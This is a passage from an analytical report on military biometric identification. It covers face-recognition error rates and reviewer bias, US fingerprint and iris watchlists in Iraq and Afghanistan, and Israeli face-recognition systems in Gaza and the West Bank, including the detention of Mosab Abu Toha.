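Operators raise the threshold to reduce false alerts to a number their soldiers can handle. With good photographs, they can do this and miss few more of the listed people. If the invented checkpoint used the older British police software, and the software's overall error rates applied there, a threshold of 0.80 would find 99 of the 100 listed people and wrongly flag about 540 others. At 0.85 it would find 97 and wrongly flag about 40. At 0.90 it would find 92 and wrongly flag almost nobody.

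Small changes to the threshold also affect false alerts in live systems. When the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's live face recognition for two British police forces, Black subjects were significantly more likely than others to get false alerts at thresholds of 0.58 and below, according to ID Tech Wire. The whole test produced one false alert at 0.62 and none at 0.64.

Poor images make the trade-off between false alerts and missed matches much worse. On Geradts's simulated video, the commercial system missed 44% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through one false match per 1,000 comparisons. With 2,000 names on the list, the system would flag about 86% of unlisted passers-by at that threshold. Raising the threshold enough to make false alerts rare would make the system miss well over 44% of the people the army wants to find.

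### Telling whether the person is in the database at all

If the person isn't in the database, the top candidate is always someone else. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this from the candidate's other stored photographs. Those photographs should also rank near the top of the results if the match is real, but much lower if it comes from an incidental likeness, such as a similar beard, expression or lighting.

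The researchers trained a small neural network on the ranks of three additional photographs. They tested it on mugshots, running each search once with the person in the database and once without. For African American men, with a recent face recognition model, the network was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for one fixed score threshold. It was still right 93.3% of the time when they shrank the searched image to 28 by 28 pixels. With an older recognition model, its accuracy on such small images was close to chance.

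Half of these test searches were for people in the database, a far higher share than at a checkpoint. If the method were used on every passer-by at the hypothetical checkpoint, and it missed 2% of the people in the database and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else, it would produce 98 correct alerts and about 400 false ones. It looks more useful as a second check on people the system has already flagged. It also needs at least two stored photographs of each person and worked best with four, but an army may have only one photograph of someone it has never detained.

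### Whether a reviewer catches the errors

The usual safeguard is a person who compares the two faces before anyone acts. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well this catches the errors of current commercial software. They ran four commercial algorithms on about 9 million pairs of photographs of different people and picked the pairs each algorithm scored as most similar within three ranges of false match rate. The loosest range was one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the strictest was one in 100,000 to one in a million. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged nine of these false matches and three genuine ones. They had no time limit, and the researchers didn't tell them what the algorithm had decided.

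The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest threshold range and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict threshold lets through fewer false matches, but those that remain are the closest look-alikes, which people also find hard to tell apart. The number of false matches the volunteers accepted also differed nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs.

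At the invented checkpoint, with 100 listed people and the 5.5% rate, a reviewer who matched these figures, accepting 67% of the correct alerts and 8.5% of the false ones, would confirm about 60 of the 90 listed people flagged and about 93 of the 1,095 others. Review would raise the share of correct alerts from 7.6% to 39%, but the reviewer would also release about 30 people whom the cameras had correctly identified. With only 10 listed people in the crowd, about 6 of the 99 people the reviewer confirmed would be on the list.

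Real reviewers might do better, because the researchers chose hard pairs of both kinds and trained examiners usually outperform novices. But the photographs were all high quality, and a search of a large database will find closer look-alikes than this study could. In an earlier study cited in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), even professional examiners picked out the right person only about 70% of the time from lists of eight similar passport photographs.

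Soldiers who come from elsewhere have a further disadvantage because, as *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* explains, people are worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have seen less of. Grother considers software far better than people at matching unfamiliar faces, especially when the person comparing them is tired, untrained, rushed or looking at a population that is new to them. He thinks people may still be better at recognising faces they know well, telling siblings apart, and ruling out a match when a small feature, such as a scar, appears in only one image.

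### Reviewers who follow the software

Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's decision to get an unbiased measure, but a soldier at a checkpoint knows that the system has reported a match. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which people saw pairs of faces with an on-screen label that described them as the same person or different people. Participants were less accurate on pairs with wrong labels.

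*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 participants judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. They saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy, most when they had the least time, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times.

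Two details limit how far this result applies to a checkpoint. Participants saw the system's answer only after the faces had disappeared, so they couldn't look again, whereas a soldier can. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, found no significant effect. Time pressure is still realistic. At the 5.5% rate, the invented checkpoint produces an alert about every 73 seconds around the clock, and Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller at passport control.

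Distrust causes errors too. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier experiments in which people often overturned the system's correct decisions while missing its mistakes. Participants with more trust in automation benefited more from it. So telling reviewers to be sceptical won't necessarily help, because they need to be sceptical of the right alerts.

A similarity score might show checkpoint staff which alerts are doubtful. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), one group of participants saw the system's score and another saw only its verdict of match or mismatch. The groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict shifted towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. The system made no errors, so the experiment couldn't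 test whether a score helps people catch them.

Only 10% of the pairs in that experiment showed different people, because impostors are rare in real identity checks. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatches when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs, compared with 25% when they made up half the pairs. This tendency to miss rare mismatches matters most for good systems. When 82% of alerts are correct, a reviewer gets used to confirming them, and the false alerts are close look-alikes. A reviewer may also get used to dismissing alerts when fewer than 1% are correct, and let the wanted person go.

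### When a witness confirms the match

Soldiers who doubt a match might show the photograph to an informant or a neighbour. American police do something similar when they put the person the software found into a photo line-up, and several wrongful arrests have resulted because a witness picked that person. Argueta and colleagues tested whether the size of the searched database affects such line-ups. Their 104 participants studied photographs of a man until they could sort his pictures from those of similar men, took a one-minute break, and then saw six photographs one at a time. Some line-ups replaced the man with the innocent person whom the software ranked as most similar to him in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots.

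| Mugshots searched | Participants who picked the innocent look-alike | Average for each of the five other innocent men |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| about 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% |

Participants picked the look-alike hardly more often than anyone else in the line-up when the databases were small, but more than twice as often as the other men on average when the database was the largest. A larger search finds a closer look-alike, so a witness who then picks him is partly repeating the software's mistake. When the right man was present, participants picked him about 55% of the time.

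The evidence is thin in places. The study used eight target faces, all African American men, and the 20.2% comes from 21 picks in 104 line-ups. The researchers also conclude that larger databases make witnesses more confident in wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who picked someone had an average confidence of 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest, and the difference between the largest and smallest was not statistically significant. Real databases are much bigger than those in the study. Police searched about 49 million photographs in the case of Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested in Michigan.

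An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect they identified by face recognition unless other evidence also points to that person. An army could apply the same rule to face matches and require evidence that does not depend on appearance. A fingerprint would work, since two men who look alike have different prints, but only if the watchlist includes the wanted man's prints.

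## Fingerprint and iris watchlists in Iraq and Afghanistan

US forces ran a biometric programme in Iraq and Afghanistan that recorded fingerprints, irises and faces. A device that compares ten clear fingerprints and two irises will very rarely confuse two living people. Most of the programme's known errors have other causes, such as wrong names in the records and doubtful conclusions about what a fingerprint on a bomb proves.

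### Whom the troops enrolled

The US military first used this technology on its bases in the Balkans in the early 2000s, The Guardian (2010) reported. In Iraq, commanders feared that attackers would get onto bases by posing as local workers. Troops soon enrolled people far from the bases too. According to Brookings' *The enduring risks posed by biometric identification systems*, these included Iraqis who applied for police jobs or just passed through a checkpoint, because forged papers and stolen uniforms could not defeat a scan.

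The Iraqi database held about 750,000 records in August 2007, according to *Iraqi Biometric Identification System*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. Informed Comment (2021) reports that the Pentagon had about 4.8 million records from Iraq and Afghanistan by 2011. *Defense Biometrics* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 1.6 million enrolments in Afghanistan, which leaves about 3.2 million for Iraq. Soldiers often enrolled the same person more than once, and the 1.6 million Afghan enrolments covered only 1.1 million people. At the same ratio, the Iraqi records would cover about 2.2 million people, or one Iraqi in 14. The Deccan Herald also gives the figure of 2.2 million.

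In Afghanistan the aim was to enrol nearly everyone. In its 2011 *Commander's Guide to Biometrics in Afghanistan*, the US Army told soldiers on cordon operations to "enroll everyone", including the dead. In each village they were to record at least all men of military age, along with their address, occupation and tribe. Public Intelligence, a website that publishes restricted documents, quotes the guide in its article *Identity Dominance* (2014). A hospital at Bagram airbase took iris scans and fingerprints from incoming patients. Patrols also told village men to go to the mosque for enrolment and stopped others at random, according to Biometric Update's *Afghanistan using biometrics on wide scale for security*.

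The military wanted to take away insurgents' anonymity, and a register of residents also made strangers easier to spot. Colonel Craig Osborne, who ran the US biometrics task force in Afghanistan, told The Guardian that a newcomer "might be a potential threat just because they are new to that area".

### Devices and the central database

Soldiers used three main devices. The Biometrics Automated Toolset was a laptop with a separate fingerprint scanner, iris scanner and camera. The Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE) combined all three in one handheld unit. The Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit (SEEK) added a keyboard for typing in a name and other details. By 2012 US forces had more than 7,000 devices in Afghanistan.

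A device first compared a new scan with a watchlist in its own memory, so a soldier could get an answer without a network connection. When the soldier next connected the device, the record passed through a chain of servers in Afghanistan to the Automated Biometric Identification System, the Pentagon's central database in West Virginia. That system compared the record with earlier enrolments and fingerprints from bombs, and kept it for later searches. According to Public Intelligence, the search also covered 90 million fingerprint entries from the Department of Homeland Security and 55 million from the FBI.

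The US programme manager in Iraq warned in 2007 that the biometric database could "become a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands". The Taliban seized American biometric devices in Afghanistan in 2021.

### Getting on and off the watchlist

The Army's guide defined the people on the watchlist as those who were "threats, potential threats, or who simply merit tracking", so a person could be listed without evidence of a crime or a fighting role. The Afghan list had five levels and more than 33,000 names. Depending on the level, soldiers who met a listed person would detain him, question him, keep him off US bases, bar him from training or a job, or just track his movements and contacts.

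Units nominated people for the watchlist, and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center in Virginia checked whether the nominations met Pentagon and intelligence standards, according to the doctrine quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics play significant role in new US Army intelligence doctrine*. Units could also ask the analysts to remove someone. Public Intelligence's account mentions no way for listed people to request their own removal.

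Some Afghans said they had lost jobs or foreign visas because of a watchlist flag, according to Defense One's *Biometrics now way of life in Afghanistan* (2012). US officials said they vetted entries to protect people's rights, but the rules were classified, so outsiders could not check how strict the vetting was. Vetting before a listing is also a poor substitute for a hearing afterwards, because the vetters see only the file. If the file contains a false accusation, the accused person is often best able to explain it.

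### From a bomb fragment to a trial

When soldiers found a bomb or its remains, they could send the pieces to a military laboratory. Technicians there looked for latent prints, the marks that fingers leave on a surface. They also examined weapons, sticky tape and receipts for money transfers.

The laboratory sent usable prints to the central database, where a search could identify the person straight away if he was already enrolled. Otherwise, the print stayed on file and the system compared it with later enrolments. After a hit, the National Ground Intelligence Center wrote a report on the person's history and the threat he might pose. The biometrics task force in Afghanistan then notified the right unit, and analysts could add him to the watchlist so that the next soldier to scan him would get an alert.

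GAO describes a man whom soldiers enrolled during an operation in March 2009. Two years later, a laboratory recovered fingerprints from a piece of evidence, and the database matched them to him. When he enrolled voluntarily as a local hire in November 2011, the system linked him to the evidence again. GAO does not report what happened to him.

In February 2012, US-led and Afghan troops scanned more than a hundred men in a village in Khost province. One of them, Mohammad Zahid, was 22 and said he was a student. He was not the target of the operation and carried nothing suspicious, but his fingerprint reportedly matched one from a bomb cache that troops had found the year before. An Afghan court convicted him. He denied any connection to the Taliban and testified that he did not know why his prints were there.

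The match alone could not show that Zahid had built a bomb. A fingerprint shows that a person touched an object, but not when or why. The cache also held mobile phones and battery packs, which people handle for ordinary reasons. A print on the sticky side of tape inside a bomb would be much stronger evidence. Public Intelligence reports in one passage that Zahid's print was on the bomb and in another that it was on bomb-making equipment, so it is hard to judge how strong the case was.

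The US and its allies were then moving from detention under the law of war, which requires no criminal charge, towards trials in Afghan courts. The Army reported in its guide that these courts had begun to convict people on biometric evidence alone. Public Intelligence also cites research in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, which found that the Afghan National Security Court convicted in "almost every case" in which a biometric match linked the defendant to the weapon or other instrument of the crime. The conviction rate could mean either that prosecutors brought only strong cases or that judges treated a match as proof of guilt.

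Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which covers non-international conflicts, forbids sentencing anyone without a judgment from a regular court that gives the accused the basic guarantees of a fair trial. A trial would arguably fall short of this standard if the defendant had no real chance to test the fingerprint match or to offer an innocent explanation for the print.

### The stop at Sarenzai

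The programme's best-known success is an arrest in the village of Sarenzai, Kandahar province, on 4 June 2012, which Zwanenburg uses as his example. Jacobsen (2021), in *First Platoon*, reconstructs it from interviews with the soldiers. The platoon had already enrolled about a hundred local men of military age. One soldier noticed a man with a white beard and a dark turban whom nobody recognised, and who changed direction when their eyes met. The platoon leader questioned him through an interpreter and found his answers suspicious.

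Private James Skelton then scanned the man with a SEEK. The device could not hold the full watchlist, so it carried a shorter list of people the military expected to find in the area. The fingerprints matched an entry for the second most wanted Taliban member in southern Afghanistan. The lieutenant checked the result several times. The soldiers handcuffed the man and led him away while his wife screamed and one of the children hit a soldier.

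Much less is known about what happened next. In her account of the arrest, Jacobsen presumes that the man ended up in the American-built prison at Parwan, next to Bagram, and reports no charge or trial. The match was probably correct, because the device compared fingerprints from a living person with a short list. The claim that he was a Taliban leader rests on the file, and the evidence behind it is not public. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the system could find someone on its list than that the list was accurate.

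### Biometrics in the targeting process

The geographer Derek Gregory notes in *Biometric war* (Geographical Imaginations, 2014) that the Army's guide made biometrics part of the targeting cycle. GAO likewise defines biometrics-enabled intelligence as information that, among other things, "facilitates individual targeting". In US military usage, a target can be someone to capture, question or kill.

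As well as stopping wanted people at checkpoints, coalition and Afghan forces used biometric watchlists and "be on the lookout" messages to hunt for particular people (Pendall and Sieg 2014). A fingerprint on a piece of tape could therefore lead a unit to search for one man. The fingerprint alone could not establish whether the unit could lawfully attack him, which depended on his role and conduct.

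The Congressional Research Service cites a Government Accountability Office count that the Pentagon used biometrics to "capture or kill" 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017. The public figures do not separate the captures from the killings.

### The claimed benefits

In the same period, the Pentagon used biometrics to refuse 92,000 people access to military bases. That is 54 refusals for every person captured or killed, so by these counts the programme mainly kept people off bases. An Afghan who was wrongly refused access could lose his job, but a wrongful raid was much more dangerous.

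Pendall and Sieg report that arrests and warrants rose in eastern Afghanistan and that insurgent cells found it harder to operate. They were describing a military programme in a military journal, and their claims do not show how much of the change came from biometrics. When a reporter asked in 2011 how many suspects the Afghan government's own system had caught, the answer was "None", according to the Taipei Times (2011).

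GAO reports that the US programme identified about 3,000 "known enemy combatants" in Afghanistan from 2004 to 2011. The Taipei Times gives the same number for the period since 2007, but describes them as suspects on the two most serious watchlists for *possible* insurgents or terrorists. If these are the same 3,000 people, the official total of enemy fighters is a count of watchlist hits and would include anyone whom analysts had listed by mistake.

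US forces had to enrol about 370 people for each of these identifications. Karimi (2025), in *Tracking and Targeting*, sees a contradiction in the American surveillance effort between "too much information and too little knowledge". The low ratio does not by itself mean the effort failed, because a latent print can be matched to its owner only if he is enrolled, and soldiers cannot know in advance who that will be. But the others bore the burden of having their fingerprints and irises stored in a foreign army's database and included in every later search.

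### Failures in collecting and sending the data

GAO's auditors looked mainly for reasons why insurgents escaped detection. They did not measure how often the system pointed to the wrong person.

Many of the problems began with enrolment. Jacobsen describes farmers whose hands were so dirty that a good scan could take a whole packet of baby wipes. The soldier had to roll each finger with steady pressure and keep direct sunlight off the person's eyes. Commanders often sent the wrong people for training, such as vehicle drivers, and in one case gave the work to Marine musicians who had received no biometrics training before deployment. Poor prints mostly cause the system to miss true matches. Taking fingerprints in the wrong order can also hide a match if the software compares prints from different fingers, and a detainee procedure from Bagram, CJTF-101's *Biographical and Biometric Data*,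 includes a warning against it.

GAO (2008) found that the Pentagon, in its hurry to meet immediate needs in both wars, had not specified a standard set of biometric data for units to collect. If one unit took only fingerprints and another only irises, no search could connect their records.

Records were often slow to reach the central database in West Virginia. The specification for the laptop system in Afghanistan allowed four hours, but between 2009 and 2011 some records took 15 days or more. Mountains, crowded networks and long missions caused some of the delay. Once a record arrived, matching it and sending a response took an average of 22 minutes. Special operations forces, who sent their data by satellite, could get an answer in two to seven minutes. GAO warned that soldiers might release an insurgent before the answer came, and might not meet him again for months or years. A delay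 could presumably also harm an innocent man if soldiers held him while they waited.

In the summer of 2011, Army officials found that about 4,000 of the 33,000 sets of biometrics in the Afghan watchlist, or about 12%, had become separated from the identities they belonged to. In October, 1,800 were still separated. Officials said faults in synchronising the data during transmission were probably part of the cause. Central Command, which ran the war, told GAO that the Pentagon's biometrics project manager was responsible for the accuracy of data in transit, but the project manager's office said it was not responsible.

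GAO treated these separations as a cause of misses, because a fingerprint without a name cannot identify anyone. They could also lead to a misidentification if someone reattached a print to the wrong name. There is no public evidence that this happened, but nobody was responsible for the data in transit, so such a mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A wrong record after a killing

In July 2012, a month after the Sarenzai arrest, the same platoon got a new leader, Clint Lorance. Within days he ordered his soldiers to fire on three Afghans who had been riding a motorcycle, and two of them died. A court martial convicted him of murder and sentenced him to 19 years in prison. His lawyers later cited biometric data to argue that the dead men were Taliban fighters. President Trump pardoned Lorance in 2019.

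Jacobsen concluded that the two men were grape farmers. According to HistoryNet's review of her book, one of the lawyers had connected them to known bomb makers through similar but incorrect names and other data. Lorance had allegedly told his soldiers not to collect biometrics from the bodies, according to Biometric Update's *Misuse of biometric system won accused U.S. war criminal a presidential pardon*. So the claim rested on names, which Afghan records spell in many ways and which many people share, rather than on a comparison between the dead men's fingerprints and the database.

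This was an error in linking records and involved no false biometric match. But the lawyers could present the link as biometric evidence because the names came from biometric files. Fingerprints from the bodies might have settled the question if the men were already enrolled and their records had the right names.

### Where wrongful detention is documented

GAO's audits of the programme do not identify anyone whom US forces wrongly detained because of a biometric error, but GAO was not looking for such cases. Accounts of individual cases are incomplete. In 2010, a Guardian reporter saw soldiers near Kandahar scan a goat herder. The device showed a rising percentage chance that he was on the watchlist. The figure never reached 100%, but the soldiers took him to an outpost for interrogation. The article does not say whether he was the man on the watchlist. Zahid's conviction is documented,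 but the only evidence of his innocence is his own account.

The clearest wrongful detention over a fingerprint from a bombing happened in the United States. *Distinguishing Friend from Foe* (Mitchell, 2013), an article on the law of battlefield biometrics, cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched him to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings and detained him for two weeks. The military programme also searched very large databases for matches to partial prints, so it was open to the same error. Public Intelligence notes that the accuracy of the systems used for matches in Afghan cases is unknown.

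US forces probably detained some people wrongly through this programme. They enrolled over a million Afghans, put some people on the watchlist who only merited tracking, and treated having touched an object as a reason for arrest. The number of wrongful detentions is unknown, and even a rough estimate would be a guess.

Mitchell argues that underdeveloped law and policy on battlefield biometrics left Afghans exposed to misidentification and to misuse of their data. She proposes ten non-binding guidelines for states. A simple rule requiring the military to record the outcome of every match would have made it possible to count the errors.

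### What the US military uses now

The Pentagon kept the central database and the watchlist after these wars, and in 2021 US soldiers in Syria were using biometrics to vet local truck drivers who supplied them. The Marine Corps replaced its earlier devices in 2017 with the Identity Dominance System, which uses a laptop with biometric sensors. GAO's *Defense Biometrics*, the page for a separate 2011 audit, records that the Pentagon also began to require independent evidence that a device meets its technical standards before it can send records to the central database.

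In 2017 GAO reported that the programme had moved towards regular funding but operators lacked confidence in the technology, according to Defense One's *GAO Finds Pentagon Still Struggling with Biometrics* (2017). The Pentagon's inspector general found in November 2023 that some units used devices that could not encrypt their data, and that the Pentagon did not require proof that units had wiped or destroyed old devices. The Pentagon was due to revise its biometrics directive by the end of 2024 to fix this.

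## Face recognition and detention in Gaza and the West Bank

Israeli forces in Gaza use cameras to compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist. In the West Bank, they use face recognition to decide who may pass a checkpoint. Unlike the fingerprint scanners American soldiers used in Afghanistan, these systems don't require physical contact. Either system can lead soldiers to detain someone. The law allows long detention without charge only for people who are dangerous. A face match provides only a name, so the case for holding someone depends mostly on the record linked to that name.

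### Who is on the Gaza watchlist

Most of what the public knows about the Gaza programme comes from Frenkel's March 2024 report in The New York Times. Israeli military intelligence runs the programme, including through Unit 8200, which specialises in electronic and cyber intelligence. The military first used it to look for the hostages Hamas took on 7 October 2023. Unit 8200 also had orders to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who had taken part in the attack, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post. Officers went through security camera footage and videos Hamas had posted, and the Israeli company Corsight supplied the face recognition. After the ground offensive began, officers increasingly used the programme to find anyone with ties to Hamas or another armed group.

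That expansion made misidentification more likely. If a face on the list comes from footage of the attack, a correct match is itself evidence of what the man did. For an entry listing "ties to Hamas", a correct match only provides a name, and the allegation comes from another source.

Frenkel reported that Israel asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities who they believed belonged to Hamas, then searched for those people in the hope of getting more intelligence. A prisoner may name a rival, or name anyone at all to end the questioning. The reliability of the names depends partly on how interrogators treated the prisoners. In February 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists published accounts from 58 journalists who reported abuse and torture of Palestinian journalists in Israeli prisons. The army said it treats detainees in accordance with international law, and the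 prison service said it knew of no such events. These accounts do not show that anyone coerced the prisoners who supplied names for the watchlist.

### Drone footage, Google Photos and the road south

The officers used Corsight's software to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. They also uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos, a consumer photo service, and used its search function to find the same faces in other pictures.

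Corsight advertises that its software needs less than half of a face, and its president wrote that it could work from "extreme angles, even from drones, darkness, poor quality". An officer told Frenkel that the software performed poorly when footage was grainy or faces were covered, and that it sometimes wrongly linked people to Hamas. The British test of Corsight's live system included no drone footage, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement, but NIST's and Geradts's results on poor images support the officer's account.

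Google told the newspaper that Google Photos groups similar faces and does not supply the identities of unknown people. This is consistent with the officers' account, in which the military supplied the identities. But Google Photos does not show users a similarity score or threshold, so an officer who relied on it could not choose or learn its false match rate. Corsight declined to comment. The army would not discuss its capabilities and said that it makes "significant efforts to minimize harm to the uninvolved population".

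The officials who described the programme told the newspaper that they considered it a misuse of time and resources. That gives them some reason to stress its failures, but the laboratory results would also predict false matches. The officials gave no figure for how many civilians the system wrongly flagged.

Soldiers entering Gaza carried cameras with face recognition, and the military put others on roads Palestinians were using to flee. OCHA's *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2023), a daily update from the UN's humanitarian office, describes a checkpoint on Salah al-Din Road on 18 November 2023. Displaced people told OCHA that Israeli forces directed them from a distance through two unstaffed structures, ordered them to show their identity cards and put them through what appeared to be a face scan. About 10,000 people moved south in the nine hours the road was open that day,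 about one every three seconds. Among that many people, a false positive identification rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alerts. OCHA also reported that soldiers were arresting some of those passing through. OCHA's *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel Flash Update 52* (2023) gives the same description for late November and adds that the military's security restrictions prevented any monitoring of the road on the 27th.

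### The detention of Mosab Abu Toha

Abu Toha came down the same road with his wife and children on 19 November. They were heading for the Egyptian border because the US State Department was trying to get American citizens out and his youngest son had an American passport. He described what happened in an interview for WNYC Studios' *A Harrowing Detention in Gaza*.

A soldier with a megaphone told people not to show their identity cards, just to look his way. He then called out Abu Toha, a young man with a black backpack who was holding a red-haired boy, and told him to put the boy down. Abu Toha joined a line of about 80 people and waited on his knees. About half an hour later he heard someone call his full name, Mosab Mustafa Hasan Abu Toha, although he had not shown anyone his Palestinian identity card.

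Soldiers made Abu Toha strip naked and went through his cards, one of which showed that he worked for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. A soldier called him a Hamas activist and said that Hamas members had identified him as one. Abu Toha said they were lying and asked for a photograph or other proof. The soldier slapped him and told him to provide the proof himself. Abu Toha told NPR (2024) that soldiers then drove him to a facility in Israel, where they blindfolded him and beat him during an interrogation. After hours of questions, one of them admitted they had made a mistake. The next morning they left him at the checkpoint, 54 hours after detaining him, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. They kept the family's passports and money. The army told NPR that it treats detainees in line with international standards and would review any deviations.

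The strongest evidence that a camera picked out Abu Toha is the account Israeli intelligence officers gave Frenkel. His own story is consistent with it, because the soldier singled him out by his clothes and his child before anyone used his name, as one would expect if a system had flagged his face in the crowd and a soldier then had to point him out. But a soldier picking people by eye would have done the same, and the name could have come from a slower search during the half hour he spent on his knees. Abu Toha didn't know why he was detained. His interviewer said the cause could have been a false accusation or bad information from a surveillance system, and it was probably both.

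There is better evidence that Abu Toha was accused. He said in 2023 that a soldier had told him Hamas members had named him. Months later, officers told Frenkel about the accusation from his home town. The two accounts are unlikely to agree by chance.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Abu Toha credits his release to a campaign by journalists at The New Yorker and other publications, so it was not a routine correction. Most of the 80 or so people in the line presumably had no such campaign.

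### Checkpoints in the West Bank

The Israeli military uses face recognition cameras in Gaza to find a limited set of wanted people, whereas in the West Bank it tries to keep a file on everyone. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes the system in Hebron, drawing mainly on visits, interviews with residents and soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans.

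The central database, Wolf Pack, holds photographs of Palestinians and records their relatives, permits and number plates, and whether they are wanted by Israel. A soldier who stopped someone used to phone a "war room", where an operator looked the person up and said whether to let him pass or arrest him, which often took a very long time. With Blue Wolf, a phone app, the soldier photographs the person's face and the app returns their file. It can also indicate whether to detain, arrest or release them.

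Red Wolf identifies Palestinians by their faces at checkpoint turnstiles. Residents first encountered it in 2022 at Checkpoint 56 in H2, the part of Hebron under full Israeli control, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. The settlers use other roads. Cameras photograph each Palestinian in the turnstile, and a screen shows the soldier who the person is and whether they may pass. A commander said that regular users are "lit green" before they show any identification. If the system doesn't recognise a face, the soldier can attach an identity number to the photograph, and repeats this until the software recognises the person unaided.

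The West Bank database is supposed to include everyone, so a missed match harms ordinary residents more there than in Gaza, where it lets a listed man pass. Eyad, who lives in Hebron, told Amnesty International that soldiers can say a name is not in the database, "as simple as that", and refuse to let a person through to his own house. A false match assigns a man another person's permissions or arrest order, quite possibly a brother's or cousin's.

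Enrolment errors are another risk. If a soldier attaches the wrong identity number to a face, the system can later match that face correctly and still return the wrong file. Commanders rewarded soldiers for the number of faces they captured. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that Blue Wolf ranked units by this number, with a top score of over 1,000 a week and prizes for the leading battalion. Another testimony describes a contest to add the most new names at the checkpoint. Soldiers also photographed children. In September 2021 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem filmed soldiers lining up a family outside their home for pictures. Children's faces change, so their photographs are poor records to rely on for years. Amnesty documents no case in which a soldier enrolled someone under the wrong number, and nobody has published an error rate for either system.

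Amnesty has good evidence that the systems exist. Soldiers who did not know one another described Red Wolf in similar terms, and an instructional video from the Israeli security forces acknowledges Blue Wolf. The evidence on how the systems connect is weaker, because Amnesty infers that Red Wolf draws on Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf from the similar information it shows soldiers. Amnesty chose not to contact Israeli officials during the research because it feared leaks and risks to its staff. It wrote to the government in April 2023 but had received no answer by publication. *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the army then responded that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations".

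Amnesty could not establish which companies supply the face recognition. It identified cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security in East Jerusalem, where Israeli police run a separate system called Mabat 2000. Amnesty asked the companies about their links to Israeli forces and got only a limited response.

### New evidence in 2026

In November 2026 The Guardian published an investigation based on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an army department called Rolling Stone keeps a large database of photographs of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In early 2024 the department uploaded 3.5 million of them to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The army reportedly used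 Rekognition to look for hostages and suspects. Some of the pictures came from checkpoints in Gaza at the start of the war, according to ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), which adds that The Guardian did not publish the documents.

Amazon said it has no "visibility" into what customers do in its cloud, and the army said it does not comment on contracts for operational needs. It is unclear whether the Rekognition project ever went into operation, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, which summarizes coverage by the newspaper Haaretz.

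If the army did search all 3.5 million photographs, false matches would have been a serious problem. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search would return an average of three or four photographs of the wrong person. The upload also suggests that photographs of displaced people who passed a camera in 2023 may have stayed in a database long after soldiers let those people through.

Screening at Gaza's crossings has been strict since the ceasefire of October 2025. Israel partly reopened the Palestinian side of the Rafah crossing with Egypt in February 2026. In July it decided to move the screening of returning Palestinians from a site near Rafah to the Kerem Shalom crossing, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail, ağır kısıtlamaların ardından Gazze'ye dönüşlerde arama noktasını Kerem Ebu Salim'e taşıdı*. Israel lets back only people on approved lists, and returnees describe hours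 of questioning and the confiscation of phones and gold jewellery. Xinhua's *Palestinian official says Rafah crossing has become "military barracks"* (2026) cites figures from Gaza's Hamas-run media office showing that only 15,456 of 41,800 people due to travel for medical treatment had crossed since the ceasefire. Neither report mentions face recognition, but an approved list can still lead to misidentification, for example when two people share a name.

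### Who may be interned

Different rules could apply to a person soldiers detain after a face recognition match, depending on where they find him and what they think he did.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Ground for holding the person | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Convention IV, Articles 42 and 43 | Enemy civilians in a state's own territory | The state's security makes internment "absolutely necessary" | By a court or board as soon as possible, then at least twice a year |
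| Geneva Convention IV, Article 78 | Civilians in occupied territory | "Imperative reasons of security" | Appeal with the least possible delay, then if possible every six months |
| Geneva Convention III, Article 5 | Captives who committed a belligerent act and whose status is in doubt | Treatment as prisoners of war until a decision | By a competent tribunal, on status |
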